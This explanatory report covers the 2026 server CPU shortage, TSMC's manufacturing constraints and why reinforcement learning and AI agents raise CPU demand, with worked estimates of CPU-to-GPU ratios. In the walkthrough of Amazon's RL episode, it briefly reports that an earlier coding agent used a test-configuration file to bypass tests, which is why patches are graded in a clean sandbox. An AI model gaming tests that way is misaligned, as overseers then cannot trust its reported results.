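# The server CPU shortage and the limits that chip manufacturing sets on AI scaling

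## What do CPUs do in an AI data centre, and how are chips made?

An AI data centre uses two main kinds of processor. Accelerators, such as Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips, do the matrix arithmetic inside AI models. General-purpose processors (CPUs) run ordinary software, such as operating systems, databases, web servers and compilers. For most of the AI boom, only accelerators were hard to buy. *Server CPUs are AI boom's next scarce commodity* (Hsiao, 2026) describes how the scarcity then spread to memory and networking equipment and, by July 2026, to server CPUs.

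The two shortages overlap because some chips of both kinds are made on the same production lines. Most of those lines belong to TSMC, the largest foundry (a company that makes chips to other companies' designs). *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) lists what TSMC makes on its 3-nanometre lines: accelerators for Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, Nvidia's Vera CPU, iPhone processors for Apple, and even some PC chips for Intel. Its publisher, SemiAnalysis, is a research firm that sells its market models to investors and chip companies. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said that AI agents, models that work through a task in many steps and run code along the way, had brought the CPU back into demand (*Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026). He added that almost all the companies designing CPUs are TSMC's customers.

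### CPU cores and accelerators

A server CPU contains dozens or hundreds of cores, each running its own stream of instructions. Much of a core's silicon exists to handle branching code, in which the result of one step decides which instructions come next, so nobody can know their order in advance. For example, a compiler, which turns source code into something a machine can run, reads a symbol, checks what kind it is, and does one of many different things depending on the answer. To run such code quickly, a core predicts which branch will come next and starts on it early. It also keeps recently used data in a large on-chip memory, the cache, so that it rarely has to wait for slower memory.

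In matrix multiplication, by contrast, no output entry depends on any other, so a chip with enough arithmetic units could work on all of them at once. Multiplying two matrices of 1,000 by 1,000 numbers gives a million entries, and each is a sum of 1,000 products (row *i* of the first matrix against column *j* of the second), which makes a billion multiplications in total. An accelerator has thousands of arithmetic units, and large groups of them carry out the same instruction on different numbers.

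In *CPUs are Back*, another SemiAnalysis piece, Wong and Patel (2026) compare those thousands of units with the tens on a CPU, and estimate that the CPU's performance and efficiency at this work are 100 to 1,000 times lower. The compiler, however, runs better on a CPU. When neighbouring units on an accelerator need to take different branches, some sit idle while the others finish, which wastes most of the chip. A buyer who is short of one kind of processor therefore cannot substitute the other.

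### Where the CPUs sit

A host CPU, also called a head node, shares a server with the accelerators, feeds them data and manages their work. Wong and Patel find that one host usually serves two or four accelerators. For example, Nvidia pairs one Vera CPU with two of its Rubin GPUs, and Google uses two x86 CPUs for eight TPUs. (Intel and AMD chips share the x86 instruction set, which is the list of basic commands a processor can execute.) A slow host leaves expensive accelerators idle, so designers of host chips favour fast cores and wide connections to memory over a large number of cores.

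Other CPUs support AI from servers that contain no accelerators. They store and index training data and decode images and video. They also run the code that agents write, and the software in which models act and receive scores during reinforcement learning (RL), which is training by trial and reward. Wong and Patel name RL and AI-written code as the main reasons that CPU demand rose sharply in late 2025. They report that at Microsoft's "Fairwater" data centres for OpenAI, a 48-megawatt building of CPUs and storage serves a 295-megawatt GPU cluster.

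The remaining server CPUs, almost certainly still the great majority, serve websites, process payments and hold company databases, as they did before ChatGPT launched in November 2022. Intel alone shipped more than 100 million of its Xeon Scalable server CPUs in the five years before that launch. Cloud companies divide each CPU into many virtual machines, which are isolated computers simulated in software, and rent them out separately. The same technique gives an agent a sandbox, a sealed-off machine where it can run its code.

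CPU-only servers that support AI are hard to separate from those that do other work, because the hardware is often identical. A Xeon can compile an agent's code one week and host an online shop the next. Wong and Patel describe AI labs competing with cloud providers for the same commodity x86 servers. An agent that searches the web also puts load on thousands of ordinary servers that are not usually counted as AI equipment. Any figure for "AI CPUs" therefore depends on which servers its author counts.

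### From wafer to server

All of these chips start as wafers, which are thin discs of silicon. Suppliers make them by growing purified silicon into solid cylinders and slicing it. The cylinders weigh over 200 pounds, according to the Semiconductor Industry Association's *Making Semiconductors Brochure* (2018). Leading factories use wafers 300 millimetres (12 inches) across, and the industry measures a factory's capacity in wafers per month.

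The factory then builds the circuit in layers. A lithography machine projects the pattern for one layer from a master plate, called a photomask, onto a light-sensitive coating on the wafer. Other machines etch the pattern into the surface, lay down metal or insulator and polish the result flat, and the process repeats for the next layer. The finest layers of the most advanced chips need extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light, whose very short wavelength allows narrower lines. Only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV machines. Masks for a single advanced design often cost tens of millions of dollars, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Rubin GPU and Vera CPU taped out*, so designers are reluctant to move a chip from one factory to another.

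A process node is one generation of this technology. TSMC's recent nodes are N5, N3 and N2; Intel's are Intel 7, Intel 3 and 18A. The names identify generations and do not give every feature's physical size in nanometres, as Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%* explains for TSMC's nodes. A newer node fits more transistors into the same area and uses less power for the same work. TSMC earned 79% of its wafer revenue in the third quarter of 2026 from 7-nanometre and newer nodes.

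Wafers spend months in the factory. During the chip shortage of about 2021, the Semiconductor Industry Association wrote, in an account carried by the trade site EMSNow, that production involves up to 1,400 process steps and takes about 12 weeks for an average wafer and 14 to 20 weeks for an advanced one. Those times may now be too short. *From Latency to Reaction* (2025), by SEMI, an association of companies that supply chip factories, estimates that the time a wafer takes has grown 14.8% a year since 2020, or roughly doubled in five years. That estimate is industry-wide and may not hold for any particular node.

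After testing, machines cut the finished wafer into separate rectangles called dies. The yield is the share of dies that work. Epoch AI, a research group that models the supply chain for AI chips, estimates that yields on advanced nodes are 50 to 85%. Larger dies have lower yields because they are more likely to contain a defect, and a single defect can ruin a die. If a wafer has room for 60 large dies, the factory gets 51 working dies at 85% yield and 30 at 50%, for the same months of work. Improving the yield therefore lets a factory produce more working chips without buying more machines.

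The next step is packaging. Every processor is mounted on a package substrate, a small, dense circuit board that connects the silicon to the server's main board. A high-end accelerator also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips placed right beside the logic die so that data reaches it quickly. TSMC joins the two with a technique called CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), which places the dies and memory stacks side by side on a finely wired base and then mounts that assembly on the substrate. Server CPUs normally use memory on separate modules, so they do not compete for HBM, but HBM production still reduces the supply of memory for servers. SEMI and Chiam and colleagues both estimate that a bit of HBM takes about three times as much wafer capacity as a bit of ordinary memory, so memory makers that switch production lines to HBM have much less capacity left for server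 memory.

Packaging also wastes some good silicon, because a failed package takes its die and its memory with it. Epoch AI accounts for this with a simple formula:

wafers needed = chips ÷ (chips' worth of dies per wafer × die yield × packaging yield)

Making a million accelerators with two large dies each takes about 50,000 wafers, assuming round figures of 60 dies per wafer, 70% die yield and 95% packaging yield.

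Epoch AI allows one to four weeks for testing and dicing, then about eight more for CoWoS, final assembly and final tests. In its model, a finished wafer becomes a shipped accelerator after about ten weeks. Fabrication takes another 14 to 20 weeks before that, so an accelerator takes about 24 to 30 weeks from blank wafer to shipment. A CPU with simpler packaging is a little quicker. ECIA, the trade association for electronic components, gives four to eight weeks for final assembly and test, which makes 18 to 28 weeks in total. These times assume that the factory has a free slot. In a shortage, customers also wait for a slot, which lengthens lead times, the waits between order and delivery.

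Companies such as Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron then mount the processors on boards and build them into servers and racks. This step is quick compared with the rest of the chain. Foxconn's chairman, Young Liu, said the company can make one tray for Nvidia's Vera Rubin servers every minute, Taiwan News reported in mid-2026. A standard rack holds 18 processor trays.

### Who makes what

Intel is the only large designer of server CPUs that also manufactures them. It makes its current Xeons on the Intel 3 node and has factories in Ireland, Oregon and Arizona and packaging plants in New Mexico and Malaysia, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel shifts production capacity from consumer to server CPUs* (2026). AMD gave up its own factories years ago and relies on TSMC for all its CPU and GPU wafers at 7 nanometres or smaller, according to its filings, excerpted in PolicyRisk's *AMD*. Nvidia, Amazon,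 Google and Microsoft also use TSMC. Their CPUs run the instruction set of Arm, a British company that licenses its designs and has recently begun to develop its own server CPU.

| Designer | Server CPUs | Accelerators | Main manufacturer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel | Xeon (x86) | minor products | Intel |
| AMD | EPYC (x86) | Instinct | TSMC |
| Nvidia | Grace, Vera (Arm) | Blackwell, Rubin | TSMC |
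| Amazon | Graviton (Arm) | Trainium | TSMC |
| Google | Axion (Arm) | TPU | TSMC |
| Microsoft | Cobalt (Arm) | Maia | TSMC |
| Arm | Phoenix (Arm) | none | TSMC |

Intel is less independent than the table suggests, because TSMC makes some of its PC processors. The table also doesn't show who makes the memory. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce the HBM, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components*.

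Epoch AI's model assumes that TSMC has 90% of the world's capacity for logic chips at 5 nanometres and below, with 85% and 95% as its low and high cases. Analysts often quote 90%, but Epoch AI suspects that their figure includes 7-nanometre lines, so it uses a range. Samsung and Intel hold most of the rest. A designer who wanted to leave TSMC would also need time. On TSMC's January results call, Wei said that it takes two or three years to design for a new advanced technology and another one or two to bring the product to volume (TSMC, 2026). He was playing down a rival, but the delay is real enough that the right-hand column of the table will not change much before the end of the decade.

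### Gigawatts and the binding constraint

Companies usually state the size of an AI data centre in gigawatts of electricity. Chip counts are harder to compare, because a 2026 accelerator does several times the work of one from 2023 and performance also varies between makers. Electrical power is the same quantity at every site, and the grid connection and cooling limit how much a site can use. If each accelerator, with its share of CPUs, networking and cooling, draws two kilowatts (a round number for illustration), a one-gigawatt site holds 500,000 of them. Gigawatt figures are not always comparable, though, because some cover the whole site and others only the computing equipment, and a gigawatt of new chips does far more computation than a gigawatt of old ones.

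The number of gigawatts the industry can add in a year depends on the input that runs out first, called the binding constraint. If a quarter's supply of wafers is enough for 1.2 million accelerators, CoWoS packaging capacity for 1.1 million and HBM for 0.9 million, the industry can ship only 0.9 million. More wafers would not raise that number, but more HBM would raise it to as much as 1.1 million, where packaging becomes the limit.

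Something close to this has happened. By Epoch AI's estimates, the four biggest designers of accelerators used 98 to 99% of all CoWoS capacity around the end of 2024. TSMC then expanded capacity quickly, and the four designers' share fell to around 85% for the rest of 2025. Their share of the world's HBM rose from about 66% in 2024 to about 90% in 2025. By March 2026, Chiam and colleagues judged that TSMC's N3 wafers were the main bottleneck and that the CoWoS constraint was easing. Each of these percentages is one estimate divided by another, and Epoch AI trusts its annual figures more than its quarterly ones, but the order of events matches what TSMC said about its packaging lines at the time.

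Electricity could also limit AI scaling. When asked about it on the January call, Wei said that cloud companies had begun planning their power five or six years earlier and had told TSMC that "silicon from TSMC is a bottleneck". Wei was relaying the claims of customers who have good reason to press TSMC for more chips, and this may not be true for a smaller company that has chips on order but no grid connection.

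CPUs belong in the same calculation, although Epoch AI's component estimates leave them out. A tray of accelerators cannot work without its host CPUs. CPU-only servers are a less strict requirement, because a lab with too few of them to run its training environments can still run its accelerators, though they spend part of their time waiting for results.

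## Why do AI agents and reinforcement learning need so many CPUs?

Almost every action a model takes, such as a search, a compile or a test, runs ordinary software on CPUs, while a model that only writes text needs little such software. That is why RL and AI-written code, the two causes Wong and Patel gave for the rise in CPU demand, lead to orders for general-purpose servers.

### Pretraining and a plain chat reply

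In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents. CPUs do much of their work before the run, when they clean the documents, remove duplicates and cut the text into tokens, the words and word fragments that a model processes. During the run, they load the prepared data from storage and stream it to the accelerators. The model's output doesn't affect what it trains on next, so engineers can prepare the data long in advance.

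A chat reply needs the CPU more often, but only briefly each time. *Characterizing CPU-Induced Slowdowns in Multi-GPU LLM Inference* (Chung, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes how the host CPU accepts the request, turns it into tokens and groups it with other people's requests. The CPU is then needed at least once for every token of the reply, to choose the token, check whether the reply has ended and launch the next round of work on the GPUs. The host CPUs that come with the accelerators normally handle all this, and the reply needs no sandbox.

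### One reinforcement-learning episode

Amazon's engineers have described how they train coding models. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sandman*, follow one attempt at one task through these steps:

1. The trainer picks a task, which consists of a bug report, a code repository frozen at a certain version and a set of tests. It requests a sandbox with two virtual CPUs and 8 gigabytes of memory. (A virtual CPU is usually one of the two threads that a physical core can run.) A CPU server fetches the task's disk image, often more than a gigabyte, and starts it.
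2. The model, running on accelerators, reads the bug report and writes a command, perhaps a search for a function's name. The sandbox executes the command and returns the output. This cycle repeats while the model edits files, installs packages, compiles and tries out its changes.
3. When the model stops, the trainer extracts the patch, meaning the lines that changed, and applies it in a second, clean sandbox. The tests run there. A clean copy makes cheating harder: one earlier agent had used a test-configuration file to bypass the tests.
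4. The test results become a score.
5. The learner, a separate group of accelerators, uses the scores to adjust the model's weights, and the next attempts use the updated model.

Under GRPO (group relative policy optimization), the algorithm Amazon uses, the model attempts each task several times, and the trainer compares each score with the group's average. If two of eight attempts pass, the average is 0.25, so each pass counts as +0.75 and each failure as −0.25, before scaling. The trainer then makes the choices in the passing attempts more likely. Because the average depends on every score, one long test run can hold up seven finished attempts. *VenusRL* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a scheduling problem. If an update needs *B* complete groups, the goal is to finish the *B*th group as early as possible, and keeping every GPU busy may not achieve that.

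The accelerators that run the model can lose time while a command executes. Zhang and colleagues profiled a coding workload in which each worker could generate text for 64 attempts at once. On average, only 76.5% of those places were active, because an attempt kept its place while its sandbox was working. A scheduler can give the place to another attempt in the meantime, which keeps the accelerators busier but increases the number of attempts in progress, each of which needs its own open sandbox.

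The learner's accelerators lose more time. In three of Amazon's four groups of training runs, the learner spent 65 to 78% of its time waiting for training data. Yan and colleagues traced 3,734 learner steps to find the cause. Running the tests accounted for 8 to 11% of step time when the trainer ran one test suite per attempt, and 38% when it ran two. Starting a fresh sandbox for grading added 4.5 to 6.8%, and starting the sandbox for the attempt added less than 1%. Much of the remaining wait was probably for the model to finish writing, since sandboxes in sampled runs were idle 74 to 91% of the time while the model wrote its next command. Slow CPUs delayed these runs but were not the main cause of the waiting.

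Environments can become the main cause of delay in reinforcement learning when sandboxes fail. *RollArt* (2025) describes training an 8-billion-parameter model on coding tasks with 32 Nvidia H800 GPUs. When environments timed out, resetting them took 78% of the time spent on attempts at the tasks.

In the tightly scheduled training cycles that Nvidia describes, tests that finish too late cannot influence the next update, so the tokens spent on those attempts are wasted. In one Nvidia example, a baseline CPU completes 45% of its evaluations within the training window, while Nvidia's Vera CPU completes up to 85%. Amazon's trainer avoids a fixed window by updating from whichever groups are complete, but a late attempt still occupies a slot that another attempt could use.

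Nvidia sells the faster chip, and an independent test suggests that core speed matters less than Nvidia's example implies. In *CPU Micro-Architectural Characteristic Sensitivity Study on CPU-Side Agentic Task Latency*, Adiletta, Ji and colleagues (2026) raised the clock speed of an Intel chip's fast cores from 2.5 to 5.5 gigahertz. The CPU side of the tasks ran only 1.15 times faster with one agent and 1.34 times faster with eight agents at once. Presumably many commands wait for a disk or a network, and a higher clock speed does not shorten that wait. The test used a chip for local machines, so a fully loaded server could behave differently.

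### One request to a deployed agent

A deployed agent goes through the same loop, but without the score or the weight update. Suppose a user asks an agent why a sales report shows the wrong totals. The agent first searches the code and reads some files, which usually takes milliseconds to seconds. It then queries the sales database to check the raw figures and looks up an error message on the web. The database server and search engine do most of the computing for those two steps, often outside the AI data centre.

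Next the agent changes the code and runs the tests. *AgentCgroup* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) recorded 144 software tasks and found that tests took 73% of the time spent on shell commands with Claude Haiku 4.5, and 45% with the smaller GLM-4.7-Flash. Finally the agent may open the report in a browser, which has to run the page's scripts and draw the page, and needs a lot of memory. *CUA-Sandbox* (2026) measured roughly two gigabytes for each web or desktop environment used to train such agents, before finding ways to share software between environments.

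*TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) measures how often real agents do these things. It covers 4,265 sessions of Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, both coding agents, collected from 43 developers between September 2025 and June 2026. On average, a request led to 8.8 model calls and 10.8 tool calls and took 4.3 minutes, though half of all requests finished within 38 seconds. The median model call read about 119,000 tokens of earlier context and wrote only 214 new ones, so the work passed back and forth between accelerators and CPUs in short turns.

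Nvidia points out that accelerators in a busy data centre serve other users during those tool calls. But an accelerator also keeps a cache in memory of its intermediate results for the conversation so far, and if a tool takes too long, other users' caches may push it out. The accelerator then has to process the whole conversation again.

This was uncommon in TraceLab's sessions. After a tool call, 97.5% of the model's input still came from the cache, compared with 84.4% after a person paused to read and type. But Zhang and colleagues saw the cache hit rate collapse in a training workload, where many long attempts competed for the same memory. So slow tools seem to waste accelerator time mainly in RL, and much less in everyday use.

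### How much of an agent's time goes to tools?

The most often quoted figure, up to about 90%, comes from *Towards Understanding, Analyzing, and Optimizing Agentic AI Execution* (Raj, Kundu and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Georgia Tech and at Intel, which sells CPUs. They ran five kinds of agent on two machines, one pairing a 64-core Intel Xeon with an Nvidia RTX Pro 6000 GPU and the other a 72-core Nvidia Grace CPU with a faster H200 GPU. The highest shares came from an agent that answers questions by searching a 115-gigabyte document collection and from a chemistry agent that computes the shapes of large molecules. With medium-sized molecules, the model took more than half of the time.

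Other groups have profiled different workloads and found different shares. *Rethinking AI Cloud Infrastructure for Agentic Serving Systems* (2026) compares several agent programs, *SPORK* (2026) separates database calls, web search and browsing, and *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026) covers a range of benchmarks and models.

| Study | Workload | Share of time outside the model |
|---|---|---|
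| Raj and colleagues | Document search | 81–89% |
| Raj and colleagues | Chemistry, large molecules | 85–88% |
| Raj and colleagues | Coding | 25–65% |
| Raj and colleagues | Arithmetic through an online calculator | 12–23% |
| Zhu and colleagues | Developers' own coding sessions | about 60% |
| Zheng and colleagues | Coding, including start-up of the sandbox | 55–60% |
| *Rethinking AI Cloud Infrastructure for Agentic Serving Systems* | Several datasets and agent programs | 13–48% |
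| *SPORK* | Database calls; web search; search and browsing | 16%; 19%; 37% |
| *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* | Several benchmarks | 2–29% |

The estimates differ partly because the groups counted different things. Most of the 55 to 60% that Zheng and colleagues found was start-up, and the tools alone took 13 to 24%. Elapsed time can also include waiting as well as CPU work. In TraceLab's sessions, calls longer than a minute were 4% of tool calls but took 85% of tool time, and some of the slow tools wait for another agent or for the user to answer a question. *SPORK*'s database calls included a simulated delay of at least two seconds.

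Tools also take a larger share of an agent's time when the model runs faster. If an agent needs 30 seconds of tool work and 30 seconds of generation, tools take half of the time. With accelerators twice as fast, they take two thirds, although the CPUs do the same work. In coding tests by Raj and colleagues, tools took 25 to 38% of the time on the slower GPU and up to 65% on the faster one. The share can therefore rise even if each task needs no more CPUs.

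The 90% figure is a weak guide to frontier systems. Raj and colleagues used models of at most 32 billion parameters, each on a single GPU, and picked tools that use the CPU heavily. These included a search method that compares the question with every document, where many products use a faster approximate index, and a summariser that runs on the CPU, used in place of a language model. TraceLab is closer to current practice because the developers it covers used the leading commercial models of the time, such as Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. But those developers were mostly researchers who build computer systems, and they probably run longer jobs than the average user.

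### When the accelerators' own host runs short of cores

Agents also make more work for the host CPU beside the accelerators. At every step, the agent sends its whole conversation so far back to the model. The accelerators can reuse cached results for the old part and process only the few hundred new tokens, but in common serving software the CPU has to convert the entire text into tokens again. In Chung and colleagues' tests, this conversion took up to about 80% of the time to first token (the delay before a reply begins) when conversations were long and many arrived together.

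They then limited the number of cores and measured the time to first token for a test request while other requests kept the server busy. With Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on four Nvidia RTX Pro 6000 GPUs, going from 5 cores to 32 cut that time more than fivefold. Across all models and machines, the improvement ranged from 1.47 to 7.11 times, and some configurations with few cores failed to answer within 200 seconds.

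The GPUs calculated at almost the same speed in every case but lost time between calculations. GPUs that share a model must exchange partial results, and none can continue until the last result arrives. When too many programs compete for CPU cores, the CPU launches work late on one GPU, and the others have to wait.

Five cores for four GPUs is a severe test, since the serving software alone runs at least six processes. A full server of the kind Chung and colleagues used has 64 cores for eight GPUs, and they consider CPU shortages rare for jobs that occupy a whole machine. An AI lab that designs its own servers is unlikely to include too few cores, but the mistake is common on shared machines. Among 4.65 million job records from two university clusters, the researchers found users who had requested a single core alongside four or eight GPUs. Adding 16 virtual CPUs to fix the shortage raises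 the cost of renting an eight-GPU cloud server by about 1.5%.

### Demand that arrives all at once

Operators need enough CPUs to handle peak demand, and RL causes sharp spikes. A training run starts its attempts at the same time, so its sandbox requests arrive together. At Amazon, requests averaged 1.8 a second in one group of runs but reached 132 in a single second when two runs started simultaneously. Over two weeks, 122 runs created 3.1 million sandboxes.

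DeepSeek, the Chinese AI lab, works on a larger scale. One job may request up to 32,000 sandboxes, according to *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang et al., 2026). One unit of the company's system serves about 3 million sandboxes a day, with up to 380,000 open at once, and the full system has hundreds of thousands of CPU cores. Set-up is a large part of the load, because all the sandboxes in a burst are set up at the same time. In one test, DeepSeek's engineers replaced compressed archives, which each sandbox had to unpack, with shared read-only files, and the whole batch of tasks finished in 45 minutes instead of 79.

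Ivan Burazin, chief executive of Daytona, which rents sandboxes to AI companies, described the same pattern in *Giving Agents Computers*, an episode of the Latent Space podcast. He said RL and model evaluations went from none of Daytona's usage to about half within months. These customers may use nothing, then ask for 100,000 CPUs, then drop back to nothing. Daytona's machines are 15% busy on average but reach 90% at peaks, so the company asks these customers to commit to capacity in advance.

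Burazin explained that they accept this because GPUs cost far more than CPUs, so leaving a GPU idle while someone finds a server wastes the more expensive machine. He has an interest in describing demand as huge and hard to handle, but Amazon's and DeepSeek's own logs show similar bursts.

Keeping sandboxes ready ties up CPU time. Yan and colleagues started a pool of grading sandboxes in advance, which cut the typical wait for one from 6.2 seconds to 0.12. But they had to reserve 2.46 times as much CPU time, mostly for idle sandboxes. Training was not clearly faster after the first step. Steps were 8.7 seconds shorter on average, with a margin of error from 38 seconds shorter to 21 seconds longer. Amazon now creates sandboxes on demand by default.

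Deployed agents behave more like ordinary web services. Burazin said that their usage peaks around noon and falls at night and at weekends, so operators can plan for it. Individual sessions are much less regular. Nvidia analysed telemetry from 163,594 agent sessions and found that over 97% had a unique profile of steps and tool calls. Most followed a long chain in which each step depends on the one before, with short bursts of parallel work, as in Nvidia's example of a 33-minute Claude Code session. Nvidia concludes that buyers should fill their fleets with one balanced CPU, and recommends Vera. The sequential chain does favour fast cores, but the variety among sessions is weaker support for that advice, because a shared fleet serves thousands of sessions at once and their combined load is far steadier than the load from any one session.

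### Why a large share of time need not mean many chips

A sandbox can take up most of an agent's time while hardly using the CPU. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, where start-up and tools took more than half of the time, the agents used an average of 8 to 13% of one core. At DeepSeek, about 90% of sandboxes used no more than 5% of the CPU capacity they had requested. Operators can therefore run many sandboxes on the same cores. At its peak, the DeepSeek unit ran 380,000 sandboxes on about 30,000 cores, more than 12 per core. Burazin equated a customer's request for half a million simultaneous sandboxes with half a million CPUs, but at DeepSeek's density they would fit on about 40,000 cores if the tasks were as light.

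Memory often runs out before CPUs do. Amazon does not share reserved capacity between sandboxes, and one type of server it uses has enough virtual CPUs for 46 of them but enough memory for only 21. More than half of that server's cores are idle when its memory is fully reserved. Zhang and colleagues also found that memory was the main limit in production. Operators reserve enough for each sandbox's peak use, so the sandboxes on one server used only about 8% of its memory on average. Some of the demand for CPU servers is therefore demand for memory, and better memory sharing would reduce it without new chips.

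Sandboxes also cost little compared with the accelerators. Yan and colleagues estimated that sandboxes in three groups of training runs cost 1.7 to 4.0% as much as the GPUs, at list prices. Zhang and colleagues report that sandboxes made up more than 60% of their non-GPU costs, which were much smaller than their GPU costs.

CPUs could make up a larger share of the cost for deployed agents, because many users share each accelerator. Chung and colleagues' cloud prices work out to about $7 an hour for one H100 GPU and 5 cents an hour for a virtual CPU. Suppose an agent works for an hour, spending 40% of the time generating text and 60% in tools, and keeps a sandbox with two virtual CPUs open for the whole hour. The sandbox costs 10 cents. If the agent had the GPU to itself while generating, the GPU would cost about $2.75 and the sandbox would be under 4% of the total. If ten agents with the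 same split of time shared the GPU equally, it would cost about 28 cents per agent, and the sandbox would be more than a quarter of each agent's total.

It is unclear how well Amazon's percentages apply to a frontier lab. Amazon's model had 35 billion parameters, of which about 3 billion are active for any one token, so generating text takes little compute. A larger model would need more GPU time, which would shrink the CPU's share. Harder tasks would raise the CPU's share. Agents that carry out research, for example by tuning a real database, need substantially more resources than those that fix bugs, according to *TideSand* (2026).

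## How many CPUs does AI need for each GPU?

Chip executives usually answer this question with a ratio of CPUs to GPUs. On Intel's results call in April 2026, its chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, said the ratio for inference, which means running finished models for users, had gone from 1:8 to 1:4 and was heading "towards parity or even better", according to The Stack. (On such calls "GPU" often stands for any accelerator.) Intel sells many CPUs and few accelerators, so it gains if buyers expect parity. Tan's prepared remarks, in Intel's *CEO/CFO Earnings Call Comments* (2026), mention a ratio "moving back towards the CPU" but give no figures for it.

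On the same call, Intel's finance chief, Dave Zinsner, said that training uses seven to eight GPUs per CPU and inference three or four, according to Wccftech's *Intel Just Had One Of Their Biggest Earnings Calls Ever* (2026). He expected agents to need about one GPU per CPU, and perhaps more CPUs than GPUs. Fortune (2026) reported the same numbers. Tom's Hardware's *Demand for data center CPUs has surged, and AI agents are responsible* gives four to eight GPUs per CPU for the chatbots of the early AI boom.

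AMD's July 2026 launch slides show inference growing from 40% to 60% of AI work, with training making up the rest (AMD, 2026). If training uses 7.5 GPUs per CPU and inference uses 3.5, the middle of Zinsner's ranges, that shift would take a fleet from roughly one CPU per 5.1 GPUs to one per 4.4. To reach one CPU per two GPUs, about 35% of the fleet's GPUs would then have to serve agents at one CPU per GPU. Intel's forecast therefore depends almost entirely on agents, the kind of work with the shortest track record.

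### Chips, cores and watts

Neither executive said which CPUs the ratio includes. If it covers only host CPUs, the server design determines it. Nvidia's Vera Rubin has one host CPU for every two GPUs, while Wong and Patel list one for every four in AMD's Helios racks and Amazon's Trainium3 servers. Parity is much easier to reach if the ratio also covers CPU-only servers. AMD now offers Helion, a rack with up to 144 CPUs and no GPUs, according to *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand* (Kovar, 2026). Eight Helios racks hold 576 GPUs and 144 host CPUs. Adding one full Helion rack raises the ratio from 1:4 to 1:2, and adding three raises it to 1:1.

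A Helios rack has about 4,600 CPU cores for its 72 GPUs, or 64 per GPU. A Vera CPU has 88 cores and serves two GPUs, which makes 44 per GPU. The Vera design therefore has about a third fewer cores per GPU than Helios, even though it has twice as many CPU chips per GPU.

Cores from different makers also do different amounts of work. AMD estimates that a server with two of its 256-core Venice chips has up to 2.2 times the throughput of a server with two Veras on a standard benchmark of ordinary software. The Venice server has 2.9 times as many cores, so each Vera core does roughly a third more work at full load. Vera's 44 cores per GPU are therefore equivalent to about 58 Venice cores, so the two designs have nearly equal CPU throughput per GPU.

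At Microsoft's Fairwater site, a 48-megawatt building of CPUs and storage sits beside a 295-megawatt GPU cluster, a power ratio of about 1:6. Converting that to chips takes some guesses. If each accelerator draws two kilowatts with its share of the server, and each CPU in the other building draws one kilowatt with its memory and storage, Fairwater would have about 148,000 accelerators and 48,000 separate CPUs, or 1:3. Adding one host CPU for every four accelerators brings the total to more than one CPU for every two accelerators. If storage took half of the 48 megawatts, the total would fall to about one CPU per 2.4 accelerators. A site with a 1:6 power ratio may therefore have well over the one CPU per four GPUs that Tan described.

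Wong and Patel expect the CPU share of power to rise with Nvidia's Rubin generation, because accelerators gain performance per watt faster than CPUs. For example, if new accelerators did twice as much work per watt and new CPUs 1.3 times as much, Fairwater's mix of work would need about 1 watt of CPU power for every 4 watts of accelerator power.

### Working out the CPUs for 10,000 agents

An operator can avoid these ambiguities by starting from the work:

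busy cores = agents running at once × share of time spent in tools × cores per tool call

If 10,000 agents each spend 40% of their time in tools and use two cores per call, they keep 10,000 × 0.4 × 2 = 8,000 cores busy. That is about 42 of the largest chips in AMD's 2024 Turin generation, which have 192 cores each. An operator who reserves two cores for every agent, whether or not it is running a tool, needs 20,000 cores, or about 104 chips.

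With other chips, the same number of cores takes a very different number of CPUs. The core counts and power ratings below come from the footnotes to AMD's *The Agentic Era Runs on a CPU Foundation* (2026).

| Chip | Cores | Watts | Chips for 8,000 cores | Chips for 20,000 cores | Power for 8,000 cores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMD Turin | 192 | 500 | 42 | 104 | 21 kW |
| AMD Venice | 256 | 400 | 31 | 78 | 13 kW |
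| Nvidia Vera | 88 | 450 | 91 | 227 | 41 kW |

The table favors AMD because it treats all cores as equal. AMD also rates Venice at 400 watts when it compares agents per watt, but at 600 watts when it estimates throughput. It acknowledges in footnotes that it estimated the agent counts from the number of threads on each chip.

To turn the result into a CPU-to-GPU ratio, the operator also has to know how many GPUs the agents occupy. At any moment 6,000 of the 10,000 are waiting for the model to write. If one GPU can write for 10 agents at once, they need 600 GPUs, and 42 CPUs make a ratio of 1:14. If it can write for 50, they need only 120 GPUs and the ratio is about 1:3. With cores reserved for every agent, the two ratios become about 1:6 and almost 1:1. In general:

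CPUs per GPU = (agents per GPU × tool share × cores per call) ÷ (writing share × cores per chip)

Here the writing share is the rest of the agent's time, 60% in the example. Small models on fast GPUs raise the ratio because they serve many agents at once. A very large model lowers it because it needs many GPUs to write a single reply.

Faster accelerators raise the tool share, and therefore the ratio of CPUs to GPUs, even if agents do nothing new. If a GPU generates text twice as fast, it completes twice as many tasks, each with its own tool calls, so the formula gives twice as many CPUs per GPU. The ratio would also double for a lab that kept its number of tasks constant, because it would buy half as many GPUs and no extra CPUs.

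The number of cores per call is the least certain input. Two fully busy cores is a reasonable assumption for a compiler or a large test suite, but many commands need far less. At DeepSeek's peak density of more than 12 sandboxes per core, 10,000 agents would fit on about 800 cores, or four to five Turin chips. So 10,000 agents need anywhere from about 4 chips to 104, depending on how heavy the tasks are and how the operator allocates cores.

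### Ways to need fewer CPUs

Much of the difference between 104 chips and 42 is idle cores, which an operator can share by promising the same core to several sandboxes. Too many sandboxes may then need a core at once, but this risk is small for 10,000 agents that act independently. The number using tools at any moment averages 4,000, with a standard deviation of √(10,000 × 0.4 × 0.6), or about 49. Three standard deviations above the average is 147 extra agents, and two more chips cover them. RL attempts start in bursts, so a trainer needs far more spare capacity than a service for ordinary users.

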